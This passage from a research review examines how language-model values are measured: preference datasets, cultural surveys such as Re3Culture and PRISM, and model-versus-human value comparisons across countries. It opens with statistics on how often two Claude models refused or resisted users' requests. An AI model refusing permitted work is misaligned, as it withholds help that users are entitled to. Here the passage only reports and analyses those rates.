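The totals can be misleading, as a comparison of two Claude models shows. The table gives the share of conversations in which each model strongly resisted the user's values, for instance by refusing a request.

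| Conversations | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| All in the subjective sample | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Creative writing | 10.5% | 7.9% |
| Software development | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Opus resisted more than four times as often as the other model overall, but less often in both tasks that Huang and colleagues matched. The two models' users made different requests, and Opus received unusually many for academic papers and fiction. It may also have resisted more in tasks outside the comparison. An auditor who saw only the totals could easily attribute the difference to Opus's training, though it came partly from its users.

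Users also supply some of the values recorded for Claude. For example, if a user asks for a prayer, the extraction may record religious devotion as one of Claude's values. Claude expressed one of the user's values in about 20% of cases where it supported those values, but in only 1.2% of cases where it strongly resisted them. Resistance is therefore better evidence about training, since Claude is going against the request. Even then, the conversation doesn't show which stage of training or which examples were responsible. Finding that out requires a comparison like the one in *SEAL*, or an experiment that changes the training data.

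Huang and colleagues acknowledge that using Claude to label Claude's responses may bias the results, because a model trained to be helpful may apply helpfulness labels too readily. They suggest that it may also identify the principles behind its own answers more accurately. Labelling a sample with another developer's model would help to distinguish these possibilities.

### Deriving values from a language's own words

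Psychologists derived categories from language long before chatbots existed. Those working in the lexical tradition assume that a language develops words for the differences between people that matter to its speakers. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, describe four usual steps. Researchers collect value words, mostly from dictionaries, and remove synonyms and obscure terms. People then rate themselves or others on the remaining words, and the researchers use factor analysis or a similar method to find the dimensions behind the ratings.

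Researchers have studied values this way in Estonian and Romanian, among other languages. Starting from each language's own dictionary avoids translating a foreign list, but one personality study had to adapt the procedure for Swahili, which lacks the adjectives that such studies normally use.

The lexical and the newer methods can all produce a category called "tradition", but for different reasons.

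| Method | What the researchers compare | Why two values end up together |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical studies | People | The same people rate both highly |
| *What's In My Human Feedback?* | Pairs of replies | Both belong to one recurring difference between replies |
| *Values in the Wild* | Names of values | The names have similar meanings |
| Ye and colleagues | Language models under different prompts | The same models express both |

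Only the lexical studies provide evidence about how values are organised in people. "Ambition" and "humility" might differ greatly in meaning even if people in some society who hold one value also tend to hold the other. Clustering the names of values by meaning could not reveal this.

Ye and colleagues adapted the lexical steps to language models. Their software extracted values from text that models had written, dropped near-duplicates, and measured the remaining values in 693 "subjects" (33 models under 21 prompts each). They found five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. They argue that this list suits language models better than Schwartz's. They also argue that ValueLex, a 2024 attempt at the same task, collected its words in a biased way and never tested the result.

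The paper's own tests are not very convincing. On the Comparative Fit Index, the five factors scored 0.68, against 0.56 for Schwartz's four broad groups and 0.23 for his ten values. All three scores are far below the 0.90 that researchers usually expect, and on a common measure of misfit the five factors did slightly worse than both the four groups and the ten values. The comparison also favoured the new list, because its factors came from the same set of measurements, while items were matched to Schwartz's values using a language model's word similarities.

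The 693 subjects are a bigger concern because the prompts told each model which values to hold. A prompt that favoured excitement would raise "boldness" and "adventure" together in all 33 models, so some of the structure may come from the prompt writers' choices.

### English text and cross-cultural coverage

None of these new lists can claim to cover the world's values. Movva and colleagues removed non-English data so they could check the results themselves, and Ye and colleagues worked only in English. Huang and colleagues included conversations in other languages but reduced every value to a short English phrase, which they say may underrepresent other cultures. For example, if other languages distinguish kinds of duty that English calls by one name, the English labels lose that distinction.

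The methods also tend to discard rare values. An autoencoder with 32 features does best by describing the most common differences. To protect privacy, Huang and colleagues deleted anything that appeared in only one or a few conversations. Ye and colleagues kept the more frequent of two overlapping values. Each of these steps can drop a value that matters greatly to a small community, even if the data include members of that community.

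English data can still contain cultural differences. In Community Alignment, preferences for "traditional, cautious, authority-respecting choices" differed significantly by annotators' country, as did preferences for sustainability and for prose over outlines. The regressions treat every choice as independent, though some annotators made hundreds, so the tiny p-values overstate the evidence. The results also cover only people who were willing and able to take part in English.

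Movva and colleagues expect their method to work in other languages if the embedding and labelling models also work in them. Suitable data is starting to appear. For example, *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses votes from Compar:IA, a French counterpart of LMArena, although it studies the form of the answers rather than their values.

A fair test would derive categories separately in several languages, have native speakers name them in their own words, and only then look for matches, much as researchers compared the dimensions of the Chinese Value Survey with Hofstede's. Categories found in only one language would still be candidates for the taxonomy if annotators elsewhere could learn to recognise them.

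## Datasets that ask people about their values directly

A label on a reply describes the text, so an auditor has to guess what the annotator cared about. Some newer datasets reduce this guesswork by asking people about their values and recording the answers alongside their judgments of requests and replies. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) introduced one of the most detailed of these datasets, Re3Culture, which covers China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

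### How Re3Culture collected its answers

People qualified as members of a community if their nationality, ethnicity, residence, language, family background and sense of identity together showed long familiarity with it. They also had to be at least somewhat familiar with language models. Yao and colleagues then picked participants in batches, favouring groups that still had few participants, because they wanted many kinds of people from each community rather than an exact match to the census. Local firms recruited the participants because Prolific, a website where researchers hire people for studies, had only dozens of members in China and Singapore.

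The paper reports more than 700 participants in its abstract and 924 in its tables. All 924 completed the questionnaires, but far fewer gave situated answers (answers about a concrete situation). The middle column of this table shows how many did, calculated by dividing the number of situated answers by the average per person.

| | People who completed questionnaires | People who gave situated answers | Situated answers |
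|---|---|---|---|
| China | 210 | 134 | 2,047 |
| Japan | 186 | 100 | 1,314 |
| South Korea | 186 | 97 | 1,167 |
| Singapore | 342 | 173 | 1,874 |
| Total | 924 | 504 | 6,402 |

Participants first filled in the 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire and Hofstede's *Values Survey Module 2013*. They then repeated the following steps, usually about a dozen times:

1. They chose a topic, such as family or work, and wrote three to five principles about how people in their culture should behave.
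2. They chose a question, and kept it only if they gave it at least 4 points for its importance in their culture, its difference from other cultures and its realism.
3. They picked the values that mattered to the question from a list of about a dozen, added their own if necessary, and ranked them.
4. They wrote an answer guided by those priorities and listed behaviour to avoid.

They did the last two steps twice, first from the point of view of their community and then from their own.

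Hofstede's questionnaire is not well suited to this design because its owner rules out using it to compare individuals. Yao and colleagues accept that its dimensions describe whole cultural groups, but they also used it to compare demographic groups within each culture. The dataset links each participant's answers to their other records, so users could easily calculate individual scores. Those scores would mean little because answers to Hofstede's questions barely correlate with one another across individuals.

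The Schwartz answers are more useful, but reviewers sent back questionnaires in which the answers to certain opposed items did not differ in direction. If those items represent opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, people who care about both values had to answer again, so the data will fit the circle better than people's real priorities do.

### Differences within and between cultures

On the Schwartz questionnaire, demographic groups within a culture were 0.306 apart by the paper's distance measure, while cultures were 0.354 apart. Yao and colleagues conclude that a dataset needs many kinds of people from the right community.

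The two figures are probably less alike than they look, because a demographic group is much smaller than a national sample, and small groups differ more by chance. If the figures are average differences between group means, on answers with a standard deviation of 1, chance alone would produce a difference of about 0.18 between groups of 40 people, but only 0.08 between groups of 200. Allowing for this would lower the demographic figure to about 0.25 and the cultural one to about 0.34.

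The result also depends on which cultures are compared. China, Japan and South Korea share Confucian influences, so adding Nigeria or Sweden would probably increase the distance between cultures. In Singapore, the demographic groups include Chinese, Malay and Indian residents, whom another study might have treated as separate cultures. The result is still good evidence for recruiting widely within each country, and it agrees with the small intraclass correlations in cross-national surveys. It does not show that age or region matters almost as much as culture worldwide.

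Yao and colleagues also found that a small random subset of a community resembled the full sample more closely than another culture's sample did. The subset is part of the full sample, so some of that resemblance is automatic. Comparing two separate halves of each community would have been fairer.

### Questions selected for cultural difference

The candidate questions came from chat logs and older datasets. GPT-5.2 first selected those whose answers depend on values, then searched the web for evidence that people face such situations. Language models then answered each question as members of different cultures, and a question remained only if the priorities, positions and reasons in the answers differed enough between cultures. The final requirement was that the participants considered the question culturally distinctive.

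This filter is a sensible way to find questions worth asking, but it means the situated answers can't be used to estimate how much the four cultures differ in general, because they would differ less on a random sample of requests. The filter also depends on the models' predictions about cultures. If Korean and Japanese families disagree about something but the models predict that they agree, participants never see the question. The questionnaire results avoid both problems, since everyone answered the same items.

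The list of values also came from models. Yao and colleagues collected 544,447 value phrases from models that answered either as members of a culture or from their own default perspective, and grouped the phrases into 396 entries. The most common entry, "maintaining social harmony and stability", covered 5% of the phrases, more than twice the share of the next. Participants chose from a short selection of these entries, translated into their own language. They could also add values, but ticking a listed phrase takes less effort than writing one. Counting how often participants added values would be a simple test of whether the list fits each community.

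### Questionnaire profiles and concrete decisions

Someone who rates self-direction above conformity on Schwartz's questionnaire might still rank respect for the father's wishes above the freedom to choose a career when considering the bakery dilemma. To see how often this happens, Yao and colleagues used a language model to match the values people had selected to Schwartz's ten values. They then used each person's questionnaire answers to predict which of two values that person would rank higher in a given situation. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

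Errors in the assignment could have lowered that figure. "Maintaining social harmony and stability" might count as security or conformity, and respecting other people's choices might count as self-direction or universalism. But even if the model's errors had made 40% of the comparisons random, accuracy on the rest would be only 55%. The questionnaire also adds noise because it has only two items for most values.

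A more serious limitation is that the test covers only values a person had already selected as relevant, about three per answer. Someone who rates tradition highly may select it in situations where others never think of it, and the test doesn't measure whether the questionnaire predicts that. The questions were also hard cases, because they had to involve a real conflict of values. The 53% therefore means that a questionnaire does little to predict how a person will settle a dilemma, but it may predict better which considerations they will raise.

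An older dataset supports the same conclusion. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), participants rated how important various qualities of a model's answers were to them, then talked to models and rated the same qualities in context. The two sets of ratings correlated only weakly. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the task design could explain this.

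Priorities in Re3Culture also changed with the topic. The table shows how much weight two of Schwartz's values received, averaged over the four cultures.

| Topic | Conformity | Self-direction |
|---|---|---|
| Law, rights and social justice | 0.201 | 0.153 |
| Personal life choices | 0.115 | 0.361 |

The list of options may account for some of this reversal. A question about life choices is likely to offer options such as "making your own major life choices", and a question about law is likely to offer options about following rules. If half of the options for life choices belonged to self-direction, random selection would produce a weight higher than 0.361. Yao and colleagues could check this by comparing the values people selected with the values offered. The averages also combine different people and questions, so they don't show that any one person changed priorities.

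Even so, people probably don't give conformity the same weight in choosing a career as in obeying the law. A developer who wants to know how annotators would resolve family dilemmas should ask them about those dilemmas directly, and use the questionnaire mainly to check that the group includes people with different priorities.

### Personal values and perceived expectations

Re3Culture separates participants' personal values from what they believe their community expects. One Singaporean participant answered a question about whether people should stay in the background and avoid the spotlight. Speaking for the community, the participant ranked modesty first and advised people to be humble about their successes. In the personal answer, the participant ranked rewarding competence first and objected to forcing anyone to stay in the background.

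Both kinds of answer can be useful. Someone writing a speech for a colleague's wedding may need to know what the guests will expect, while someone choosing a career may care more about what people with similar values chose. In the bakery dilemma, a model could describe what the father's generation is likely to expect without presenting it as the user's duty.

Across the dataset, the personal and community profiles were similar but not identical. The procedure makes the size of the gap hard to interpret. Participants gave the community's answer first, which may have encouraged them to say something different for themselves. Reviewers also returned a participant's work when more than 80% of the paired answers were highly similar, so people who largely share their community's values may have had to exaggerate their differences.

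Under a separate rule, reviewers checked the community answers against mainstream values and rejected those they considered stereotypical or typical of only a very small minority. This keeps out careless answers but makes each community look more united than its members believe it to be. A reviewer who misjudges what is mainstream could also reject accurate answers. Reviewers did not check the personal answers this way, so those are better for studying disagreement.

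Perceived expectations may also be wrong. Most members of a community could privately favour the design job while believing that everyone else would choose the bakery. Researchers can look for such cases in the paired answers by comparing what participants value, on average, with what they think their community values. Yao and colleagues warn that perceptions may lag behind changes in personal priorities. They also found that language models simulating community members usually produced results closer to the perceived expectations than to personal values. Replacing human participants with simulations could therefore preserve perceived expectations that no longer match many members' values.

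### Why people preferred a reply

Preference data would need little extra labelling if people mostly chose the replies that agreed with their values. Yao and colleagues tested whether people do this using PRISM, a dataset for which 1,500 people talked to 21 language models in late 2023. Each participant had about six conversations: two on anything they liked, two on something that reflected their values, and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each reply on a slider.

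Yao and colleagues used a language model to classify the reasons participants gave in their written feedback on the conversations about values and controversies. Participants could give several reasons.

| Reason | Share of feedback |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 55.7% |
| Factual accuracy | 29.5% |
| Fluency | 17.4% |
| Diversity | 11.7% |
| Agreement with values | 11.4% |

The 11.4% figure for values probably understates how often value agreement influenced participants' choices, which is what Yao and colleagues wanted to know. PRISM's instructions asked participants to comment on the conversation as a whole, including what an ideal interaction would look like and what was missing, so the figure shows only how often they raised value agreement unprompted. Someone who picked a reply because it shared their view of abortion could reasonably have written that the answers were too short.

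PRISM has more direct evidence of why participants chose a response. After each conversation, they rated statements of the form "I chose this response because it was well-written", with one statement for each quality, including the response's values. An analysis of those ratings might instead overstate the importance of values. Kirk and colleagues found that such ratings tended to bunch at the top of the scale, so nearly every quality could appear important.

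If values drove people's choices between replies, people should mention values more often when the replies differ more in values. Yao and colleagues sorted the pairs of replies into quarters by how much the two replies differed in values. Mentions of value agreement rose from 5.7% in the most similar quarter to 15.5% in the next, then fell to 13.9% and 10.4%. They emphasise that the increase did not continue. But the rate in the other three quarters averaged 13%, more than twice the rate in the most similar quarter, so the difference in values seems to have had some effect. PRISM limited replies to about 50 words, which leaves a model little text to infer values from.

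Participants' general opinions do suggest that values matter less to many of them than quality. Before the conversations, they rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, and that of value alignment at 54. Ratings of value alignment had a standard deviation of 26, so some people considered it essential and others hardly cared. Preferences in PRISM are therefore weak evidence about values even if the true share is several times 11.4%.

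*DiverValue-Bench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) turned PRISM's importance ratings into profiles with seven "value dimensions": creativity, fluency, factuality, diversity, safety, personalisation and helpfulness. Most of these are qualities of an answer rather than values a person holds, and the list omits the one PRISM rating that concerned value alignment. GPT-4o then wrote new questions, each with one answer that suited a person's profile and one that did not. Human reviewers who expressed a preference agreed with the intended choice 96.8% of the time. This confirms that the answers fit the profiles, but a model could do well on the benchmark without learning anything about family duty or tradition.

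Re3Culture has people rank their values before they write an answer, so their values don't have to be inferred from their choices. The rankings show differences that the answers alone would not. For example, a participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted media companies held responsible for spreading misinformation, but the first cared mainly about accuracy and the second about public safety and social order.

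Yao and colleagues had a language model judge whether participants' answers were consistent with their ranked values, and it judged 95.3% of them consistent. But participants were told to make their answers consistent, and reviewers returned those that were not. When the researchers swapped the top two values in each ranking, the model still judged 84.5% of the answers consistent. Most answers therefore show which values a person considered but not which came first, so researchers who need the order have to ask for it.

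### Offering people different answers

If all the replies express the same values, annotators can't reveal their own values by choosing among them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents the Community Alignment dataset, which a team of mostly Meta researchers designed to address this problem.

Zhang and colleagues first surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests and chose among four replies to each. For most requests, one reply leaned towards one end of an Inglehart-Welzel dimension, another leaned towards the opposite end, and a third was balanced. The fourth was the ordinary reply of Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests. People's choices varied widely in every country, but the models' English replies almost always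 favoured secular-rational and self-expression values. The researchers calculated that the models matched only 41% of people's preferences.

Some of the spread among people is probably noise. If the requests were split equally between the two dimensions, each person answered about seven on each, and fewer counted because the main analysis excluded choices of the Llama reply. Someone who chose at random in five requests would get a score with a standard deviation of 0.18, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the two ends of the dimension. Many people with no consistent preference would therefore appear to lean one way, so the 41% may be too low. The finding that models lean in one direction is more secure, because Zhang and colleagues collected 20 replies from each model to every request.

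Researchers usually sample each candidate reply independently. With this method, only 15% of sets of four contained a traditional reply on average. Zhang and colleagues instead told one model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60%, and the share with a reply favouring survival values rose from 30% to 53%.

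Each conversation in Community Alignment starts with three such replies and one ordinary Llama reply. The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons, and annotators explained their choice in 44% of them. These explanations concern a particular choice, so they would be a better test than PRISM's general feedback of how often people choose based on their values.

A model instructed to vary its replies by representing diverse values may insert a value where it doesn't belong. This could be why Community Alignment's annotators so often saw irrelevant advice about sustainability. Developers could reduce this problem by having people from the relevant communities remove replies that nobody there would plausibly give, before annotators compare the rest.

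### Asking people what a good answer should do

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) sought public input on the Model Spec, the document that describes how OpenAI's models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four replies to each of up to 20 requests and explained their choices. Three replies reflected different opinions about the best answer, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth without being told to reflect a particular opinion.

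A language model also ranked the replies according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the 80% is not a clean measure of support for the Model Spec, because the ranking model had already learned from human preferences. Having the same model rank the replies without the Model Spec would show how much of the agreement the document explains.

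*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of participants' reasons from the same study. After ranking the replies, people rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. The cleaned dataset has about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. Some criteria conflict. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral and religious commentary, while another was to include the Islamic context.

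To test the criteria, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people rank new replies to 140 of the requests. Individuals preferred the reply that scored higher on the criteria in a little over 60% of comparisons, and the criteria matched the group's average ranking in about 75% of pairs. The figure for individuals is modest partly because people disagree with one another and partly because all the new replies were versions of an earlier favourite.

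People gave these criteria after making their choices, so the criteria may include justifications people thought of only later. Many concern content or format, such as citing statistics or supplying a short script, so inferring values from them takes a further step. A condensed version of the dataset keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria per request. It is easier to use for scoring, but an auditor studying cultural disagreement needs the full version because the condensed one removes conflicts between criteria.

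### Who takes part, and how many answer the same question

The four projects recruited people in different ways.

| Dataset | People | Selection | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | Members of Prolific, with UK and US samples matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and quotas for other regions | English |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | Annotators from a data-labelling platform in five countries, including 2,215 in subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity | 66% of comparisons not in English |
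| Re3Culture | 924 | Members of four communities, chosen to cover many demographic groups | Local languages |
| OpenAI's public input | About 1,000 | Residents of 19 countries, about a third of them in the US | Had to read English, but could give reasons in their own language |

Requiring English distorts some samples more than others. Far fewer people read English in Brazil or Japan than in the Netherlands, and those who do are often better educated or more familiar with other countries than the rest of the population. Balancing such a sample by age and gender doesn't correct for this. Re3Culture and Community Alignment avoid the language problem, but their participants still had to be willing to do paid annotation. Only the preliminary survey for Community Alignment aimed to represent whole national populations, matching participants to each country on age, gender, education and region.

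Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to show how much recruitment can matter. They repeatedly drew small groups of participants, let each group pick a model by its average rating, and checked how much other people liked that model. Smaller groups more often picked a model that the wider population rated poorly. The models picked by groups of 100 white Americans did well with the US sample as a whole but worse with its non-white members, which the overall average concealed. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a US participant's first choice among the available replies.

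The number of people who answer the same question also matters. In PRISM, people wrote their own opening messages, so two countries may appear to disagree because their participants raised different subjects. Re3Culture gave people shared questions to choose from, but its 6,402 situated answers cover 4,219 different questions, or about 1.5 answers per question. The dataset can show broad tendencies across a topic, but not how South Koreans divide over a particular dilemma.

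Community Alignment has 2,582 requests with at least ten annotators each, and OpenAI's criteria come from about 17 people per request. If a community is evenly split on a question, the share observed in a random sample has a standard error of 16 percentage points with ten people, 12 with 17, and 5 with 100. With a fixed budget, a developer could put a small set of important dilemmas to 100 people in each community and ask fewer people each of the remaining questions to cover more topics.

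## Experiments with model survey answers and value-specific training

Surveying people about their values is slow and expensive, but a language model can answer the same questions in minutes. Many researchers therefore compare a finished model's answers with people's to find out whose values it comes closest to. Others train models on data selected for a single value and check what else changes, which can show how a dataset affects a model.

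### Ten models and 50,116 respondents

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, used the European Social Survey of 2023 and 2024, which covered 29 European countries and Israel. Ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek answered each question 20 times in English, and the researchers used each model's most common answer. They dropped eight items that at least one model never answered, which left 45. These included Schwartz's 21 items and questions on subjects such as climate change, gender equality and gay rights.

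For one person, one model and one question, agreement is:

A = 1 − |a_person − a_model| / R

Here a_person and a_model are the two answers, and R is the number of answer options. If a person answers 2 and the model answers 4 on a six-option question, A is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. A person's overall score is the average over all questions.

Average agreement ranged from 0.58 to 0.75 across the models, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model shares more of people's values. If people's answers were spread evenly from 0 to 10, a model that always answered 5 would score 0.75, while one that always answered 10 would score 0.55. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, are also the two that Wightman and colleagues describe as tending towards the midpoint.

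Differences between groups of people are more informative. Swedes agreed with the models most and Bulgarians least, a gap of 0.09, or about half a point on a six-option question. The gap was 0.05 between Protestants and Muslims and only 0.01 between men and women. People with more education, higher incomes or less religious commitment tended to agree with the models more. Wightman and colleagues checked how a model that always chose the midpoint would score, and concluded that people's tendency to give extreme answers did not explain the main patterns.

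Swedes might agree with the models more simply because Sweden has more educated and secular people. To test this, Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of 15 characteristics, including age, education, income and religion:

1. They trained a model to estimate from these characteristics how likely a person was to live in each country.
2. They divided each respondent's survey weight by the estimated probability of living in their actual country. People with a profile that was unusual for their country therefore counted more.
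3. They recalculated the country averages.

Reweighting reduced the standard deviation of the country averages by only 1% to 15%, depending on the model, which suggests that the mix of people explains little of the difference between countries. The test is weakest for religion, because the reweighted samples still differed noticeably in religious denomination, the characteristic with the widest gap in agreement. Religion could therefore explain more of the difference than the test indicates.

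### Fewer questions, a smaller role for country

Wightman and colleagues also tried to predict each person's agreement score. With all 45 items, country alone explained between 15% and 22% of the variance for most models. The lowest figure was 7%, for Mistral Large, and the highest was 28%, for Claude Opus 4.6. For every model, country explained about as much as the 15 characteristics together, or more. Country and the characteristics combined explained between 28% and 43%.

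These are shares of the variance in agreement with a model, so they can't be compared with the intraclass correlations from value surveys. If a model answers 4, people who answer 2 and 6 get the same agreement score even though they disagree with each other.

When the researchers used only Schwartz's 21 items, country explained much less of the variance for the OpenAI and DeepSeek models and both versions of Mistral Medium, in absolute terms and relative to the 15 characteristics. Claude Opus 4.6 was the clear exception. The people and the models were the same, so the choice of questions alone can change the conclusion about how much nationality matters.

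Noise probably explains some of the drop, since an average over 21 answers is noisier than one over 45. But noise would shrink the shares for country and for personal characteristics by about the same proportion, so it doesn't explain why the share for country fell proportionally more. The content of the questions is a better explanation, since cross-national surveys also found that countries differ more on specific issues, such as sexuality, than on broad goals like Schwartz's.

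A developer who audits a model with Schwartz's items alone could therefore conclude that nationality hardly matters, and then release a model that offends most of a country on a specific topic. Wightman and colleagues don't consider either set of questions more correct. Anyone who reports how well a model represents a country should at least list the questions they used.

### Naming a country in the prompt

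Developers often try to adapt a model by telling it which country to consider. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested four ways of asking 101 questions from the World Values Survey in 13 combinations of language and country. They asked the question in the local language without naming a country, told the model that the user came from the country, asked it to play a person from there, or asked it to predict how such a person would answer.

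The researchers first measured the distance between each model's ordinary English answer and the answers of people in the country. The table shows how much each prompt reduced that distance. A negative number means the answer moved further away.

| Model | Language only | User's country | Role-play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
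| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which it tied with role-play. But even the best results reduced the initial distance, which was between 0.31 and 0.37, by only about a fifth. Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79% of the prediction prompts. The gains were largest on subjects such as religion and gender roles, while trust in institutions and views of democracy remained difficult.

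The measure limits how much a prompt can improve the match, because it compares one answer from the model with a distribution of human answers. If half of a country says yes and half says no, either answer is 0.5 away from the distribution, and no prompt can reduce that. A prompt can help most where people largely agree with one another and disagree with the model's usual answer.

A model is often more accurate when asked to predict a typical answer than when asked to play a person, but personas that all gave the typical answer would be as uniform as those built from country averages.

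### Models simulate some countries better than others

Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, avoided the problem of single answers by using the probability a model gives to each answer option. They asked nine open models to simulate 2,420 groups, such as young women in Egypt, on 160 questions from the World Values Survey. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

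Average accuracy ranged from 0.54 to 0.74 across the models. Accuracy was generally higher for North America, Australia and Europe than for countries such as Egypt, Jordan and Iraq, and for most models it rose with a country's wealth and internet use. Jian and colleagues measured inequality between countries by dividing the standard deviation of the countries' accuracy by its mean, which gave values between 0.029 and 0.055. The most accurate model, GLM-4-9B, was also one of the less equal ones, at 0.049, but its accuracy for a typical country was still only about 0.04 from its average.

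Predictions for single questions could still be badly wrong. More than 95% of Iraqis and about 60% of Americans in the survey said they trusted their family completely. GLM-4-9B predicted about 40% for both. The model may do worse for Iraq partly because Iraqis agree with one another so strongly. A model that gave every answer the same probability would also do worse for Iraq than for the United States on this question. Scoring such a model in every country would show how much of the inequality comes from agreement within countries rather than from models having learned less about poorer countries.

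Jian and colleagues tried several remedies, including asking in the local language, which usually helped, sometimes by a lot. When Qwen2.5-72B simulated Jordanians choosing between freedom and security, it put all its probability on freedom in English but 79% on security in Arabic. In the survey, 90% of Jordanians chose security. However, the researchers picked this case as an illustration, and some models became less accurate in Arabic.

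Giving a model the same group's real answers to three related questions was more reliable. It made accuracy more equal for almost every model, and one way of selecting the questions nearly halved the inequality for GLM-4-9B. But it only works for groups that someone has already surveyed.

Jian and colleagues trained five models on HH-RLHF preference comparisons, labelled either by people or by a GPT model, and found no systematic gain in accuracy or equality. The human labels preserved accuracy better than the GPT labels. Choices between more and less helpful or harmless replies are unlikely to teach a model what Jordanians think about freedom. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be more accurate.

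### An audit that ranks Japan above the United States

Both of these tests judged the model against people's answers to the same questions. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) instead judged free-form advice against survey scores for individualism. Three models advised users from ten countries on ten dilemmas. In one, much like the bakery example, an eldest child has a job offer abroad and ageing parents at home. Two other language models rated each of the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

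Jeripity Venkata matched every dilemma to one of five items in the World Values Survey, converted each country's average on that item to the same 1-to-5 scale, and subtracted it from the rating of the advice. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey scores. Japan was the only country where the advice was less individualist, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes of Japan in the training data.

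The table gives averages calculated from the paper's published figures for six of the countries.

| User's country | Rating of the advice | Survey score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.86 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.15 |
| Mexico | 3.69 | 3.52 | +0.17 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

Users from China, Mexico and Japan received almost equally individualist advice. Judged against each country's survey score, the advice was far too individualist for China, about right for Mexico and too collectivist for Japan, and nearly all of that contrast comes from differences in the scores. The scores also undermine the claim that Nigeria and India had the largest gaps, because the gaps for Russia, China and Brazil, calculated the same way, were all larger than India's.

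The Japanese score is hard to accept as a measure of individualism. Japan scores higher than the United States on only two of the five items, those labelled divorce and religion. On the other three, labelled authority, gender roles and obedience, the United States averages 4.07 and Japan 3.46. Japan's overall score is higher mainly because its people are less religious and, judging by the label, more accepting of divorce. But being secular does not necessarily make someone individualist, since a secular person can still feel obliged to look after their parents.

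The conversion to a common scale adds another problem. Japan scores exactly 5.00 on two items, and China scores 1.00 on another. Jeripity Venkata explains that such averages lie at the end of the survey's answer scale, which would require everyone in the country to have given the same extreme answer. More likely, the conversion set the lowest and highest countries to 1 and 5. In that case the scores show where a country stands relative to others, so subtracting them from a rating of advice makes little sense.

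The item labels may be wrong. In the survey's seventh questionnaire, Q71, labeled as deference to authority, appears to measure confidence in the government, and Q45, labeled as divorce, appears to ask whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. Anyone reusing these scores should first check the labels against the questionnaire.

Some of the audit's findings don't depend on the survey scores. All three models strongly encouraged users to decide for themselves, and their advice was on the individualist side of the scale for every country, though only barely for India. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that models favour self-expression values. The ratings also have a weakness, because the instructions included the user's country, so the rating models may have scored identical advice differently for an Indian and an American. A better standard would be the advice people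 in each country would give in the same dilemma, which Re3Culture has begun to collect for four Asian communities.

### How stable a model's answers are

All these comparisons assume that a model's answers are reasonably stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this assumption and two others common in evaluations of cultural alignment: that a model close to a culture on a few issues will be close to it on others, and that a prompt can reliably make a model represent a culture. They found that answers shifted with the format of the question and concluded that survey-based evaluations have significant limitations.

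A 2024 study by Moore, Deshpande and Yang, which Wightman and colleagues cite, however, found models relatively consistent on value-laden questions. In Wightman and colleagues' own data, the share of answers that differed from a model's most common one ranged from 5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 25% for DeepSeek V4. When they resampled the answers, the overall agreement scores moved considerably, but the differences between groups of people barely changed. This suggests that the group differences hold up under repetition, but it doesn't address Khan and colleagues' objection, because every repetition used the same wording.

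Inconsistent answers can also look like a lack of cultural alignment. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) had models simulate, in Danish, Dutch, English or Portuguese, how a handful of random people would respond to a topic. The simulated support for the same topics varied more between attempts than the survey results did when the researchers resampled the respondents. A model's consistency was a better predictor of how closely it matched the survey than its ability in the language was.

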